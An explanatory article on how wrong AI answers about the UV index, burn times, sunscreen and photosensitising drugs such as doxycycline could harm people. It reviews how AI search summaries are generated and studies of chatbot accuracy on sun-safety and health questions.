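# Wrong AI answers about UV exposure and health: what harm they can do and how search providers guard against it

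## What happens when you ask an AI about sun exposure?

Ultraviolet (UV) radiation is the part of sunlight that burns skin and, over years of exposure, raises the risk of skin cancer. Weather services publish the UV index, a scale starting at 0 that measures how strongly sunlight burns skin at a given place and time. People used to look up the index on a weather page and read about sunscreen somewhere else, but many now ask an AI about both at once. The answer may come from a search engine or from an AI assistant, a conversational system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Google's search engine places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results and also offers AI Mode, a conversational version of Search.

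Many people ask AI chatbots about health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for Pew in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Only 5% of those who use chatbots for health found the information of little or no help. Other polls give similar figures for overall use. West Health (2026) reported one in four adults from a survey in late 2025, and figures from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, work out at about one in three for early 2026. PhillyVoice reported that ChatGPT's developer estimates more than 230 million people worldwide ask the chatbot about health and wellness each week. None of Pew's eight reasons is sun protection,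 so the survey doesn't show how many people ask about the sun. It also covers only chatbots, so it leaves out people who type a health question into Google and get an AI overview they didn't ask for.

Three questions show how much requests about the sun can differ:

- (A) "What is the UV index here now?" asks for a live reading, a fact that changes with place and time. It has one right answer, which soon goes out of date.
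- (B) "How long can I stay out without burning?" asks for a calculation. The UV index is one input, and the person's skin is another.
- (C) "Do I need extra protection while taking doxycycline?" asks for advice that depends on the person. Doxycycline is an antibiotic that doctors prescribe for acne, for various infections and to prevent malaria, and it makes some people's skin burn much more easily than usual.

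### From question to answer

When someone types the burn-time question into Google, the search engine first decides whether to write an answer at all. According to Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, overviews appear only where they add something to ordinary search. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that they may also be left out where "up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical", such as for current events and breaking stories. A UV reading has to be current, but it is not a breaking story, and Google does not publish its exact criteria, so it is unclear whether this exception applies.

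Outsiders therefore have to infer them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for searches worded as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Searches beginning with "how", like the burn-time question, produced an overview 84.3% of the time, and those beginning with "what" 60.6%. Health searches produced one 26.6% of the time, but climate searches, probably the nearest category to weather, only 7.4%. The wording of the UV-index question therefore makes an overview more likely, but its subject makes one less likely, and these figures don't show which effect is stronger.

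The health rate also deserves some caution because it comes from 278 searches, and trending searches are mostly short. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 realistic health questions in September 2026, with a median length of 31 words, and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The doxycycline question is shorter than most of those but otherwise looks similar, so it would very probably get an overview.

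Once the system has decided to answer, Google's ranking systems fetch relevant pages from the search index, and the model draws on those pages to write a response. Google calls this method retrieval-augmented generation. The model also generates several related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn might lead to searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the burn-time question, the system could search for today's UV index, for burn times by skin type and for how long sunscreen lasts.

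This may be one reason why the pages cited in an overview often differ from the ones listed below it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results. For the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues tested, the overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results.

The wording of a question also affects which sources an AI search finds. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) asked Google and Perplexity, an AI search engine, why each of 28 medical procedures is safe and then why it is dangerous. The two versions returned significantly different sources, which reinforced the slant of the question. Both systems have changed since, but someone who asks whether it is fine to sunbathe while taking doxycycline could plausibly get more reassuring sources than someone who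 asks whether it is risky.

A language model then writes the answer. Google now uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest overview questions, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. At this step the system may have to combine a UV index from one page with a table of burn times from another. Both can be correct and still produce a wrong answer together, for instance if the table applies to darker skin than the user's. When Google explained a run of odd overviews in 2024, it blamed misread queries, misread web pages and a lack of good information on some subjects. It traced one overview, about how many rocks to eat, to a satirical article that was one of the only pages on the subject. Google's 2025 document also listed mathematics as a known weakness. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the arithmetic behind a burn time is simple,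 so a wrong input is a more likely cause of error than a miscalculation.

The links beside the text are not necessarily where its statements came from. Google tells site owners that its models identify more supporting pages while writing a response. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews without citations scored about as well against doctors' criteria as overviews with them. They suggest that the system may write first and look for matching pages afterwards, or that it may rely mainly on what the model learned in training, but their data could not distinguish between these explanations. In one of their examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview told her to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. About 9% of the overviews cited nothing, rising to 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk. Among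 short, single questions, which are closer to what most people type, the overall share fell to 5.8%.

Finally, Google displays the result, usually above everything else. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* that some overviews now open expanded, which pushes the ordinary results further down the page. Google has also begun putting more links next to the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*.

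Few people click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because they appear for different kinds of searches, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

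For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned 1,065 people in January and February 2026 to see overviews as usual, have a browser extension hide them, or use AI Mode for every search. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they could see it, or 38% fewer. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. Neither study looked at health searches separately, and people may check more carefully when they are worried. But someone who never opens a page will not see its date, the town it covers or any warning further down.

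### Weather cards and answers from memory

A weather card, the box on a results page that shows the local forecast, fetches figures for the user's location from a data service and displays them in a fixed layout, without needing a language model to write anything. The card can still be wrong if the phone reports the wrong location or the forecast misses a bank of cloud, but it does not have to pick a number out of an article. It is the better tool for the UV-index question, though it cannot answer the doxycycline question. The distinction between weather cards and AI answers has also become less sharp, since by 2025 Google was describing AI Mode as a system that draws on real-time information as well as web pages.

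An assistant that answers without a web search relies on what its model learned before training ended, so it has no access to today's UV index. At best, it can give a typical value for the place and month, labelled as such, or refer the user to a forecast. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, warn that a system that lacks new medical guidance will present the old version as confidently as settled knowledge. This matters less for the doxycycline question, since doctors have known about the drug's effect on skin for decades. Searching doesn't guarantee a good answer either because, as DeVerna and colleagues also note, a system that draws on many sources will not necessarily put the reliable ones first.

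### How each question can go wrong

When someone asks for the UV index, the most obvious risk is an answer for the wrong place. In January, the index is close to 0 in Newcastle in the north of England but can pass 11 in Newcastle, New South Wales, so an answer that confuses the two would be very misleading.

A less obvious mistake is to give the UV index for the wrong day or hour. Google warns site owners that it can take several days to several months to revisit a changed page, depending on how often its systems judge that the page needs refreshing. It should revisit a frequently updated forecast page much sooner, but an article that mentions "today's UV index" may stay in the search index long after that day. Even when the page is current, forecasts commonly give the day's maximum, which falls around midday, and an answer that presents this as the current value will be far too high at eight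 in the morning. It is worse for someone to see a correct reading of 2 at breakfast, assume it holds all day and spend noon on the beach.

An AI answer may also give the right UV index but the wrong label. Under the World Health Organization's categories, 3 to 5 is moderate and 6 to 7 is high, so an answer that calls a 7 "moderate" understates the danger to anyone who reads only the label.

All of these errors also affect answers about how long someone can stay in the sun before burning, because a wrong UV index produces a wrong number of minutes. These answers can also be wrong because the system usually lacks information about how easily the person burns, unless the question includes it. And a time calculated from the 10 a.m. UV index will be too long for someone who stays out until 1 p.m., when UV is stronger.

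The fact needed to answer the doxycycline question is easy to find, and the user has already mentioned the drug. The bigger risk may be that someone taking doxycycline asks the burn-time question without mentioning it, and gets an answer that is reasonable for most people but wrong for them. The detail can also get lost in a longer conversation, since Google acknowledged in 2025 that AI Mode might not fully carry context across several follow-up questions.

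### Kinds of error

An error of commission is a false or harmful statement in an answer, and an error of omission is a needed fact or warning that the answer leaves out. Either kind can result in false reassurance, which makes a danger look smaller than it is, or over-warning, which makes it look larger and prompts needless action.

| | False reassurance | Over-warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Commission** | Giving the UV index as 2 when it is 8 | Telling everyone on doxycycline to stay indoors all day |
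| **Omission** | Giving a burn time without mentioning that some medicines shorten it | Giving a maximum of 9 without mentioning that it applies only around midday |

(The word has another use in this field: Xu and colleagues label a claim "omitted" when the answer makes it but the cited pages do not support it.)

Omissions are harder for users to catch than false statements. A sceptical reader can check a wrong number against another source, but nothing in the text shows that a warning is missing, and the cited page may lack it too. Omissions also seem to be common, as Agnoli and colleagues found that missing content accounted for most of the accuracy points that overviews lost. False reassurance can go unnoticed even after the harm is done. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a user who is wrongly told that their symptoms are harmless and never connects a later, delayed diagnosis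 with the chatbot. Sunburn is a milder example, since the redness develops over several hours and the person may blame the sunscreen.

An AI answer that overstates the risk of sun exposure often does less harm than one that understates it. Wearing an unnecessary hat is only a minor inconvenience, but a traveller in the tropics who stops taking doxycycline for fear of sunburn loses its protection against malaria.

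## How much can a wrong UV answer change the dose your skin gets?

Skin reddens in response to the total UV it receives, but the UV index measures only how fast that UV arrives. *Reassessing Impacts of Extended Daily Exposure to Low Level Solar UV Radiation* (McKenzie and Lucas, 2018) describes this as the difference between energy, which damage depends on, and power, which the index measures. A wrong index therefore harms people only if it changes how long they stay outside or how well they cover up. When it does, the extra dose is easy to calculate.

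### Burn times

WHO's *Global Solar UV Index* (2002), the World Health Organization's guide to reporting the index, defines it as:

UV index = 40 × ∫ E(λ) s(λ) dλ

E(λ) is the power of sunlight falling on a level surface at wavelength λ, and s(λ) weights each wavelength by how strongly it reddens skin. The integral adds up the weighted power between 250 and 400 nanometres, in watts per square metre. Multiplying by 40 turns small decimals into convenient numbers, so each unit of the index equals 0.025 watts per square metre of burn-weighted UV.

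The other quantity is the minimal erythemal dose (MED), the smallest UV dose that visibly reddens a given person's unprotected skin. A watt is one joule per second, so an MED in joules per square metre gives a time in seconds:

Time to redden = MED / (0.025 × UV index)

*Public Health Messages Associated with Low UV Index Values Need Reconsideration* (Lehmann, Pfahlberg and colleagues, 2019) lists average MEDs for the six skin types that dermatologists use. The burn times below are calculated from those averages using the formula.

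| Skin type | Usual reaction to sun | Average MED (J/m²) | Minutes at index 3 | Minutes at index 6 | Minutes at index 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Burns severely, hardly tans | 200 | 44 | 22 | 13 |
| II | Usually burns severely, tans lightly | 250 | 56 | 28 | 17 |
| III | Burns moderately, tans | 400 | 89 | 44 | 27 |
| IV | Burns minimally, tans easily | 600 | 133 | 67 | 40 |
| V | Rarely burns, tans substantially | 850 | 189 | 94 | 57 |
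| VI | Does not normally burn | 1,000 | 222 | 111 | 67 |

The times for fair skin roughly match those in *Time and Place as Modifiers of Personal UV Exposure* (Diffey, 2018), which gives about an hour at an index of 3 to 4 and as little as 10 minutes at 11 or more. However, the dermatologist Y. Linda Liou told Sara Bock, in an interview for the University of California San Diego, that some lighter skin can burn in under 5 minutes at an index of 11. The formula gives 12 minutes for skin type I, the most sensitive. A 5-minute burn would require an MED of about 80, less than half the average for that type. Some people may be that sensitive, but the figure is too short for most. Published MEDs also differ. *UV index-based model for predicting synthesis of (pre-)vitamin D3* uses 600 for skin type V instead of 850, which cuts the burn time at index 10 from 57 minutes to 40. An AI answer could therefore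 quote a respectable source accurately and still give a burn time that is quite inaccurate.

Lehmann and colleagues analysed 14,431 daily UV records from nine German stations, all from days when the index peaked at 2 or below, and their results can be used to check the formula. On days with an index of 2, someone with skin type II would have needed a median of 1.5 hours to receive one MED, and the formula gives 1.4. For skin type IV the median was 4.5 hours, but the formula gives only 3.3, because the published index describes the strongest half hour of the day and the sun is weaker before and after. The detectors also lay flat, and skin that directly faces a low sun can receive up to 40% more UV than a level surface.

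### A 3 that should be a 10

Suppose someone with an MED of 250 joules per square metre asks an AI for the UV index, and it answers 3 when the true value is 10. They would expect their skin to redden after about 56 minutes, but they receive a reddening dose in about 17. If they stay out for 56 minutes, they receive 833 joules per square metre, or about 3.3 MED.

The 3.3 is just 10 divided by 3. The person's MED cancels out, so anyone who stays exactly as long as the wrong index allows receives 3.3 times their own reddening dose. (For someone with very dark skin, that would mean staying nearly four hours, and the index would fall in the meantime.)

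If the answer is instead too high, giving a UV index of 10 when the true index is 3, the same person goes indoors after 17 minutes with a dose of 0.3 MED. They lose 39 minutes outside, and their skin shows no effect.

A small error has a small effect. Someone who stays out for the burn time at an index of 8 receives 1.25 MED if the index is really 10, which causes slight reddening, and WHO's advice is the same at both levels. Errors that cross an index of 3 are worse than the ratio between the true and reported values would indicate, because WHO's guide says no protection is required below 3. Someone who believes the index is 2 has no reason to work out a burn time. If it is really 8, a person with skin type II who spends two hours at a picnic without sunscreen receives nearly 6 MED.

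All of this assumes that people act on the number, which one randomised trial comes close to testing. *The Use of Commercially Available Personal UV-meters Does Cause Less Safe Tanning* (Zipoli, 2008) reports on 91 volunteers aged 21 to 23 who kept sun diaries over a summer, some with a cheap personal UV meter and some without. The meters gave an average index of 5.6, while a professional instrument at the same latitude recorded 7.3. On days when they sunbathed, volunteers with meters stayed out longer than those without (228 minutes against 209), used sunscreen less often (41% against 47%) and burned more often (28% against 22%).

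One explanation is that the low readings falsely reassured the volunteers. The other, also raised in the study, is that people who see a middling index decide they don't need sunscreen, in which case accurate meters might have had the same effect. The trial had no group with accurate meters, so it can't distinguish between the two. The volunteers stayed out 9% longer, when readings that low would have justified 30% longer, which suggests that few of them were timing themselves by the index. The burn-time formula probably overstates how much a wrong answer changes a typical person's exposure, but it works well for someone who asks "how long can I stay out?" and follows the reply.

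### When a medicine lowers the threshold

If the same person takes a medicine that halves their MED to 125, they redden after about 8 minutes at a true index of 10. If they believe the index is 3 and use an ordinary burn-time table, they stay out for 56 minutes and receive 6.7 MED, because the two errors multiply. Even with the correct index, they would receive 2 MED by following the ordinary table.

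Halving is realistic for some drugs. In *Evaluation of Phototoxic Potential of Gemifloxacin in Healthy Volunteers Compared with Ciprofloxacin*, forty volunteers took one of two antibiotics or a placebo for a week, and the researchers then shone graded doses of light onto their backs. The average MED before treatment was up to 2.23 times the MED on ciprofloxacin, and the researchers called this mild. According to Photonet (2022), the Scottish health service's phototherapy network, even highly photosensitising drugs only rarely reach a ratio of 5. (It excepts psoralens, which doctors give on purpose to make light treatment work.)

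But halving the MED is a simplification for doxycycline, which reacts mainly to long-wave UVA, according to *Evaluation of Drug-Associated Phototoxicity Under 980 nm Near-Infrared Laser Irradiation*. UVA makes up most of the UV that reaches the ground, but reddening normal skin takes about 1,000 times as much UVA as shorter-wave UVB, so the index gives UVA very little weight. A low index is therefore less reassuring for someone on doxycycline than for everyone else, even when the number is right.

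The share of people on doxycycline who react to sunlight is uncertain. *Doxycycline-induced photosensitivity in patients treated for erythema migrans* found reactions in 16 (1.9%) of 858 patients taking it for the rash of early Lyme disease. *Doxycycline for Malaria Chemoprophylaxis and Treatment* gives a range of 7.3% to 21.2% for people taking it against malaria. It also describes a study of acne patients in which light triggered a rash in 20% of those on 150 mg a day and 42% of those on 200 mg. Differences in dose, skin type and sunshine probably explain some of the variation.

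An AI could warn in every burn-time answer that some medicines make skin more sensitive to light, and the warning would apply to many people. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health*, a review of the evidence, cites an analysis of more than 745 million drugs dispensed in Germany and Austria, nearly half of which could sensitise skin to light. Reported reactions are much rarer. They made up less than 0.1% of some 430,000 reports in a Japanese database of drug side effects, although mild cases may be mistaken for ordinary sunburn. A short prompt to check one's medicines seems proportionate for any of these drugs, but telling everyone who takes one to avoid the sun would not be.

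### Sunscreen

The sun protection factor (SPF) is the MED with sunscreen divided by the MED without it, so a sunscreen lets through about 1/SPF of the burning UV, or 6.7% for SPF 15 and 3.3% for SPF 30. In the 3-versus-10 example, SPF 30 would cut the dose from 3.3 MED to 0.11 MED, so the wrong answer would not cause a burn.

The SPF on the label assumes a thick, even layer, and WHO warns that the protection depends critically on correct application. If someone spreads SPF 30 so thinly that it works like SPF 10, they receive 0.33 MED, which is still harmless in the short term. If it works like SPF 3, they receive 1.1 MED and their skin reddens. These effective SPFs are illustrative. Any patch they miss, often an ear or the back of the neck, gets the full 3.3 MED. Liou suggests using a quarter of a teaspoon of sunscreen for the face and a shot glass full for the body, and reapplying every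 90 minutes.

An AI could easily multiply the burn time by the SPF and present the result as the time someone can spend on the beach. For skin type II at index 10, 17 minutes times an SPF of 30 comes to more than eight hours. WHO says that people should never use sunscreen to prolong their time in the sun, but it is less clear whether they do so in practice. *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation* (Autier, Doré and colleagues, 2000) cites an earlier randomised trial in which sunscreen use could lengthen deliberate sun exposure. But in *Randomized controlled trial testing the impact of high-protection sunscreens on sun-exposure behavior*, people with a high-SPF product sunbathed no longer than those with a low-SPF one (12.9 hours a week against 14.6), and fewer of them burned (14% against 24%).

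### Cloud, mountains, snow and water

The correct index for the nearest town can still be wrong for the place where someone is standing. UV rises by 10% to 12% with every 1,000 metres of altitude, according to WHO, so an index of 5 at sea level becomes about 6 on a 2,000-metre mountain. Fresh snow can reflect up to 80% of UV, which WHO says can double overall exposure. The index measures only the UV falling on a level surface, so it leaves out most of the UV that snow reflects onto a face. If that mountain is covered in fresh snow, someone with skin type II could redden in about 14 minutes, instead of the 33 minutes calculated from the sea-level index.

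Other surroundings change the dose less. Dry beach sand reflects about 15% of UV and sea foam about 25%. Half a metre under water, UV is still 40% as strong as at the surface, and a swimmer's shoulders are often above the water, so swimming gives little protection. Shade cuts UV by half or more.

The effect of cloud is harder to quantify. WHO's guide gives two figures for how much UV can pass through light cloud, over 90% in one place and up to 80% in another. Forecasters usually allow for the cloud they expect, and WHO asks those who don't to label their figure "clear sky". An AI answer that drops the label may overstate the index on a cloudy day. Understating the index is more dangerous, and this happens when a user sees a grey sky and lowers a figure that already accounts for the cloud.

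### Why health bodies avoid "safe minutes"

WHO's guide recommends against reporting burn times. It acknowledges that they are simple and that people can act on them directly, but says people take them to mean that unprotected exposure is safe until the time runs out.

The table above shows only some of the possible errors. Its MEDs are averages, and people are not very good at judging their own skin type. Doses also add up across breaks. Someone with skin type II who spends 50 minutes in the sun before lunch and 50 after it, at an index of 3, receives up to 1.8 MED, although each spell alone is under 1 MED. Skin repair between the two may reduce the effect somewhat. Redness appears too late to warn people to go indoors. *Skin Carotenoids in Public Health and Nutricosmetics* puts the first redness about four hours after exposure and the peak at 8 to 24 hours.

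Burn times also account only for redness. Lehmann and colleagues point to evidence that UV has no threshold dose for causing skin cancer, so staying in the sun until one minute before the skin would redden still carries risk.

Researchers still publish such figures. *Relationship between ultraviolet index (UVI) and first-, second- and third-degree sunburn* (Sánchez-Pérez, Vicente-Agullo and colleagues, 2019) includes a table for the public of the maximum time people can spend in the sun without burning. An AI searching for a burn time can therefore find one in a scientific journal, without the warning WHO would attach.

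McKenzie and Lucas make a good case, though, against leaving time out altogether. They call messages based on the index alone flawed because a low index is harmless only for a short stay, and a round of golf, for example, takes about four hours. Lehmann and colleagues' data support this. On 99% of days with an index of 2, which is officially "low", four hours around noon delivered more than one MED for skin type II. So an AI can report the right index and label and still falsely reassure a fair-skinned golfer. I would rather see an answer that says longer stays need protection than one that gives a number of minutes.

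### Sunburn and skin cancer

The immediate injury from a wrong UV answer is sunburn, while skin cancer comes years or decades later. Sunburn usually fades in about a day, or several days in older or fairer people, and severe cases blister.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes solar UV as carcinogenic to humans, but the pattern of exposure also seems to matter. WHO's guide links the common, rarely fatal skin cancers to long-term, repeated exposure because they appear mostly on the face, ears, neck and forearms. It identifies intense, intermittent exposure as a risk factor for melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, and also links melanoma to sunburn, particularly early in life. It calls the role of cumulative exposure in melanoma equivocal. A wrong answer on a beach holiday is likely to lead to intense, intermittent exposure.

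Most of this evidence is observational, and people who burn tend to differ from others in skin colour and habits. The best experimental evidence comes from Nambour, a town in Queensland, Australia. *Reduced melanoma after regular sunscreen use* (Green and colleagues, 2011) describes a trial there. In 1992, researchers randomly assigned 1,621 residents aged 25 to 75 either to apply sunscreen to the head and arms every day or to use it as they wished. The trial, which also tested beta carotene supplements, ran until 1996, and the researchers followed participants for another ten years.

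By then, 11 people in the daily group had developed a new melanoma, compared with 22 in the other group. The hazard ratio was 0.50, meaning half the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 1.02. Because the interval includes 1, the result narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance. For invasive melanomas, which have grown beyond the top layer of skin, the counts were 3 and 11 (hazard ratio 0.27, interval 0.08 to 0.97).

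The result for invasive melanoma looks stronger but rests on 14 cases. MDedge's *Sunscreen Found to Cut Melanoma Incidence* reported that Green and colleagues called it exploratory and advised caution. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, noted that the groups did not differ significantly in melanomas on the head and arms, where the trial had prescribed the sunscreen. With so few cases, that may be chance, but one would expect the clearest effect there. However, the comparison group could also use sunscreen, so the trial may understate its benefit compared with using none.

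The Nambour trial tested daily sunscreen use over several years. Its results make it plausible that lowering the skin's UV dose over a long period prevents melanomas, but they don't show how much one burn adds to a person's risk. For most people, the added risk is probably small. A single wrong reading would be less serious than an AI routinely understating the UV index or teaching someone to rely on burn times every summer.

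### Tanning and vitamin D

Some people look up the UV index to get more UV. The Canadian Press' *Dermatologists desperately want gen Z to stop 'tanmaxxing'* (2026) describes a social media trend for tanning when the index is highest, with little or no sunscreen. Julia Carroll, a Toronto dermatologist, told the agency that twice in June, patients had shown her texts from teenage daughters who wanted to skip school and tan because the index was high. An Ipsos poll of 1,000 young Canadians in April found that almost 40% had tanned on purpose in the past year, although 63% said they knew it was a risk. The 40% includes deliberate tanning at any UV index.

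For people who want to tan, a correct answer can do more harm than a wrong one. If an AI gives a UV index of 10 when it is actually 3, a tanner who goes out for half an hour receives less than a third of the UV they wanted. If it gives 3 when the index is 10, they might stay at home, or they might lie out for longer. The tan doesn't make up for the damage, since WHO equates a dark tan on white skin to a sunscreen of only about SPF 4.

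Some sun exposure is beneficial because skin uses UVB to make vitamin D, which bones need. The UK Health Security Agency's *What you need to know about UV (ultraviolet) radiation* (2025) says most people make enough from a short daily period outside around midday in summer, without sunscreen. It doesn't give a number of minutes because the time differs from person to person. At a UV index of 6, someone with skin type II would have to keep that period well under 28 minutes. Liou prefers supplements, arguing that the sun is an unreliable source of vitamin D and that the damage outweighs the benefit.

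Australian guidance, as reported in AusDoc's *‘Avoid routine sunscreen if you have dark skin’*, is that people with deeply pigmented skin should consider sun protection (other than sunglasses) only if they will be outside for two hours or more at an index of 3 or above, because vitamin D deficiency is the greater concern for them. By the burn-time formula, two hours at an index of 6 would slightly exceed the average MED even for skin type VI, so following the guidance carries some risk of reddening in exchange for a lower risk of deficiency. An AI that gives everyone the advice meant for fair skin would over-warn these users, who could become short of vitamin D if they followed it for months.

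## How accurate are AI answers on sun safety and health?

Few studies have tested AI answers about sun exposure, and the most direct one found no false statements. In *ChatGPT-Generated Advice on Sun Protection and Skin Cancer Prevention*, Qeyam and Al-Rusan (2026) put nine common questions to the free version of ChatGPT on 13 May 2025, including which sunscreen to use, what to wear and how to recognise a melanoma. The two dermatologists, each with more than 15 years' experience, scored the answers from 0 to 5 against the guidelines of the American Academy of Dermatology (AAD). The answers averaged 5.0 for both accuracy and clarity, 4.9 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness.

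The answer about clothing was the least complete, with a score of 3. It left out that wet clothes protect less, that feet need covering too, and that some fabrics protect far more than others. Denim has a UV protection factor (the clothing equivalent of SPF) of about 1,700, compared with about 7 for a white T-shirt. The answer also suggested clothes with mesh or ventilation for hot weather. Qeyam and Al-Rusan call this potentially misleading because an open weave lets more UV through. They didn't lower the accuracy score, since ChatGPT never claimed that mesh protects well. But someone who asked what to wear to protect their skin would probably assume that it does.

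The answers had other omissions. For example, the one on preventing skin cancer had no advice on protecting children, and the one on SPF didn't mention that sunscreen with a higher SPF needs to be reapplied just as often.

Some of the omissions the study lists don't match the answers, which it prints in full. Qeyam and Al-Rusan marked down the answer on preventing skin cancer for leaving out sunglasses with UV protection, but the printed answer recommends them. In other ways the scores look generous, because none of the nine answers mentions the UV index or that some medicines make skin burn more easily, and the raters list neither as an omission. Someone taking doxycycline, which is one of those medicines, could have asked ChatGPT when to use sunscreen and received an answer that scored 5 in every category but didn't mention this risk.

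That same answer recommends sunscreen every day, even in winter. A dermatologist scoring against WHO's threshold of 3 might have called it over-warning.

The study is also small and old. Qeyam and Al-Rusan collected one answer per question, all in a single conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. They rated the answers themselves, knowing the source. They asked for general advice without including live readings, skin types or medicines, so the results apply mainly to the easiest kind of sun-safety question.

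An earlier study, *Evaluating the appropriateness of skin cancer prevention recommendations* (2024), did add some personal details. In March 2024, Cai, Pathmarajah and colleagues asked ChatGPT, with web search, 25 general questions three times each. Dermatologists judged the answers to 24 of them appropriate. Cai's team also asked 16 questions that gave the user's country or race. The answers to 14 were appropriate, but only 9 questions got consistent answers across the three attempts. When a user in Australia asked which sunscreen was safe and recommended, one of the three answers gave no SPF. Several of the 16 questions concerned melanoma treatment, so the personal details may not be the only reason for the drop.

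The one inappropriate answer among the 25 was about the health benefits of indoor tanning. ChatGPT replied that vitamin D from tanning might lower the risk of some cancers, possibly even skin cancer. The question's assumption that there are benefits may have encouraged this answer. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports that five chatbots did much worse in February 2025. However, the researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The 50% figure therefore doesn't apply to ordinary questions, but it may be relevant to someone looking for reasons to tan.

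### Is SPF 100 only slightly better than SPF 30?

One of the answers that scored 5 for accuracy was about whether a high SPF is better than a low one. ChatGPT said that SPF 30 blocks about 97% of UVB and SPF 100 about 99%, and that this makes SPF 100 "only about 1-2% more effective".

The two percentages are right, but SPF 30 lets through 3.3% of the burning UV and SPF 100 lets through 1%, so a person wearing SPF 100 receives less than a third as much as a person wearing SPF 30.

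The difference between SPF 30 and SPF 100 rarely matters for someone who applies sunscreen carefully. Without sunscreen, a person with skin type II who spends four hours at a UV index of 10 would receive about 14.4 MED, where 1 MED is the smallest dose that reddens their skin. A proper layer of SPF 30 reduces that to 0.48 MED and SPF 100 to 0.14 MED, so they wouldn't burn with either. But if they spread the sunscreen so thinly that it gives only a third of its labelled SPF, they would receive 0.43 MED with SPF 100 and 1.4 MED with SPF 30, which is enough to burn them.

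ChatGPT added that a higher SPF is more forgiving when people apply too little, which is when the difference matters most. But a reader who remembers only the "1-2%" will think the choice hardly matters. A comparison can mislead even when every number in the answer is correct, and a score for factual accuracy may not reflect this.

### Live readings

No one appears to have published a test of AI answers about live UV readings. This is a serious gap because a wrong reading changes a person's UV dose more directly than any other error.

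The audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues included searches for weather forecasts and pollen counts, but it couldn't establish whether the figures were right. Only 48.2% of the claims in its climate category matched the cited pages, the lowest share of any category. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method, because weather pages change continuously and their software often read a page hours or days after Google had written the overview. They think many of the figures came from Google's weather data feeds and were correct at the time. If overviews also take the UV index from such a feed, it should be about as reliable as the figure on a weather card.

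*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids the timing problem by using small programs to fetch the correct answer from an authoritative website at the moment of the test. It covers 12 domains, including finance, public policy and science. The AI models tested did noticeably worse on these questions than on ones with fixed answers. Failures in finding information, such as incomplete searches and poor sources, caused 45% of the errors. A researcher could test UV answers the same way by asking several assistants for the UV index in a hundred towns and recording the official readings in the same minute.

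The closest test so far concerns weather alerts. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on real US alerts recorded over four days in October 2026. The model gave no false reassurance when it had the alert, but with only the current weather it gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases (37.7%), usually by describing conditions as calm or free of immediate threat.

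Fadurudeen also tried instructing the model to say that it couldn't see live alerts, but this didn't help. The rate of false reassurance was 44.9%, and the difference from 37.7% could easily be chance. A keyword search had suggested that the instruction worked, but it missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances that Fadurudeen found by reading the answers.

Without the alert data, the model also over-warned, reporting some level of danger on 31 of the 32 occasions when there was no alert. With the data, it still over-warned on 28 of the 32 until Fadurudeen gave it better instructions, though most of those 28 warnings were minor.

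Eleven of the 69 cases are air-quality alerts, which are more like UV readings than flood warnings are, but 11 is too few to say much about them separately. Fadurudeen built the system under test, was the only person to label the answers, and settled on the final categories after a first round of labelling. The results also may not carry over to UV questions, because a user who asks for the index wants a number, and a model without one may respond that it doesn't have it. When Fadurudeen asked only how to prepare in a given place, with no weather data or special instructions, the model always responded with a question about what the user was preparing for. An assistant that has the temperature and cloud cover but not the UV index may be the bigger risk, because it could describe a cool, bright day as mild.

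### How Google's overviews did on 3,611 health questions

The evidence is much better for health questions in general. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' marking criteria. They could grade 3,474 of the overviews that Google produced.

| What Agnoli and colleagues measured | Result | Based on |
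|---|---|---|
| Cited statements that the cited page supports (corrected estimate) | 56.7% | 12,175 statements |
| Accuracy points earned | 54.2% | 3,016 overviews |
| Completeness points earned | 21.6% | 2,922 overviews |
| Overviews with an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had anticipated | 22.2% | 2,065 overviews |
| Emergency-referral questions answered with appropriate urgency | 94.9% | 413 overviews |

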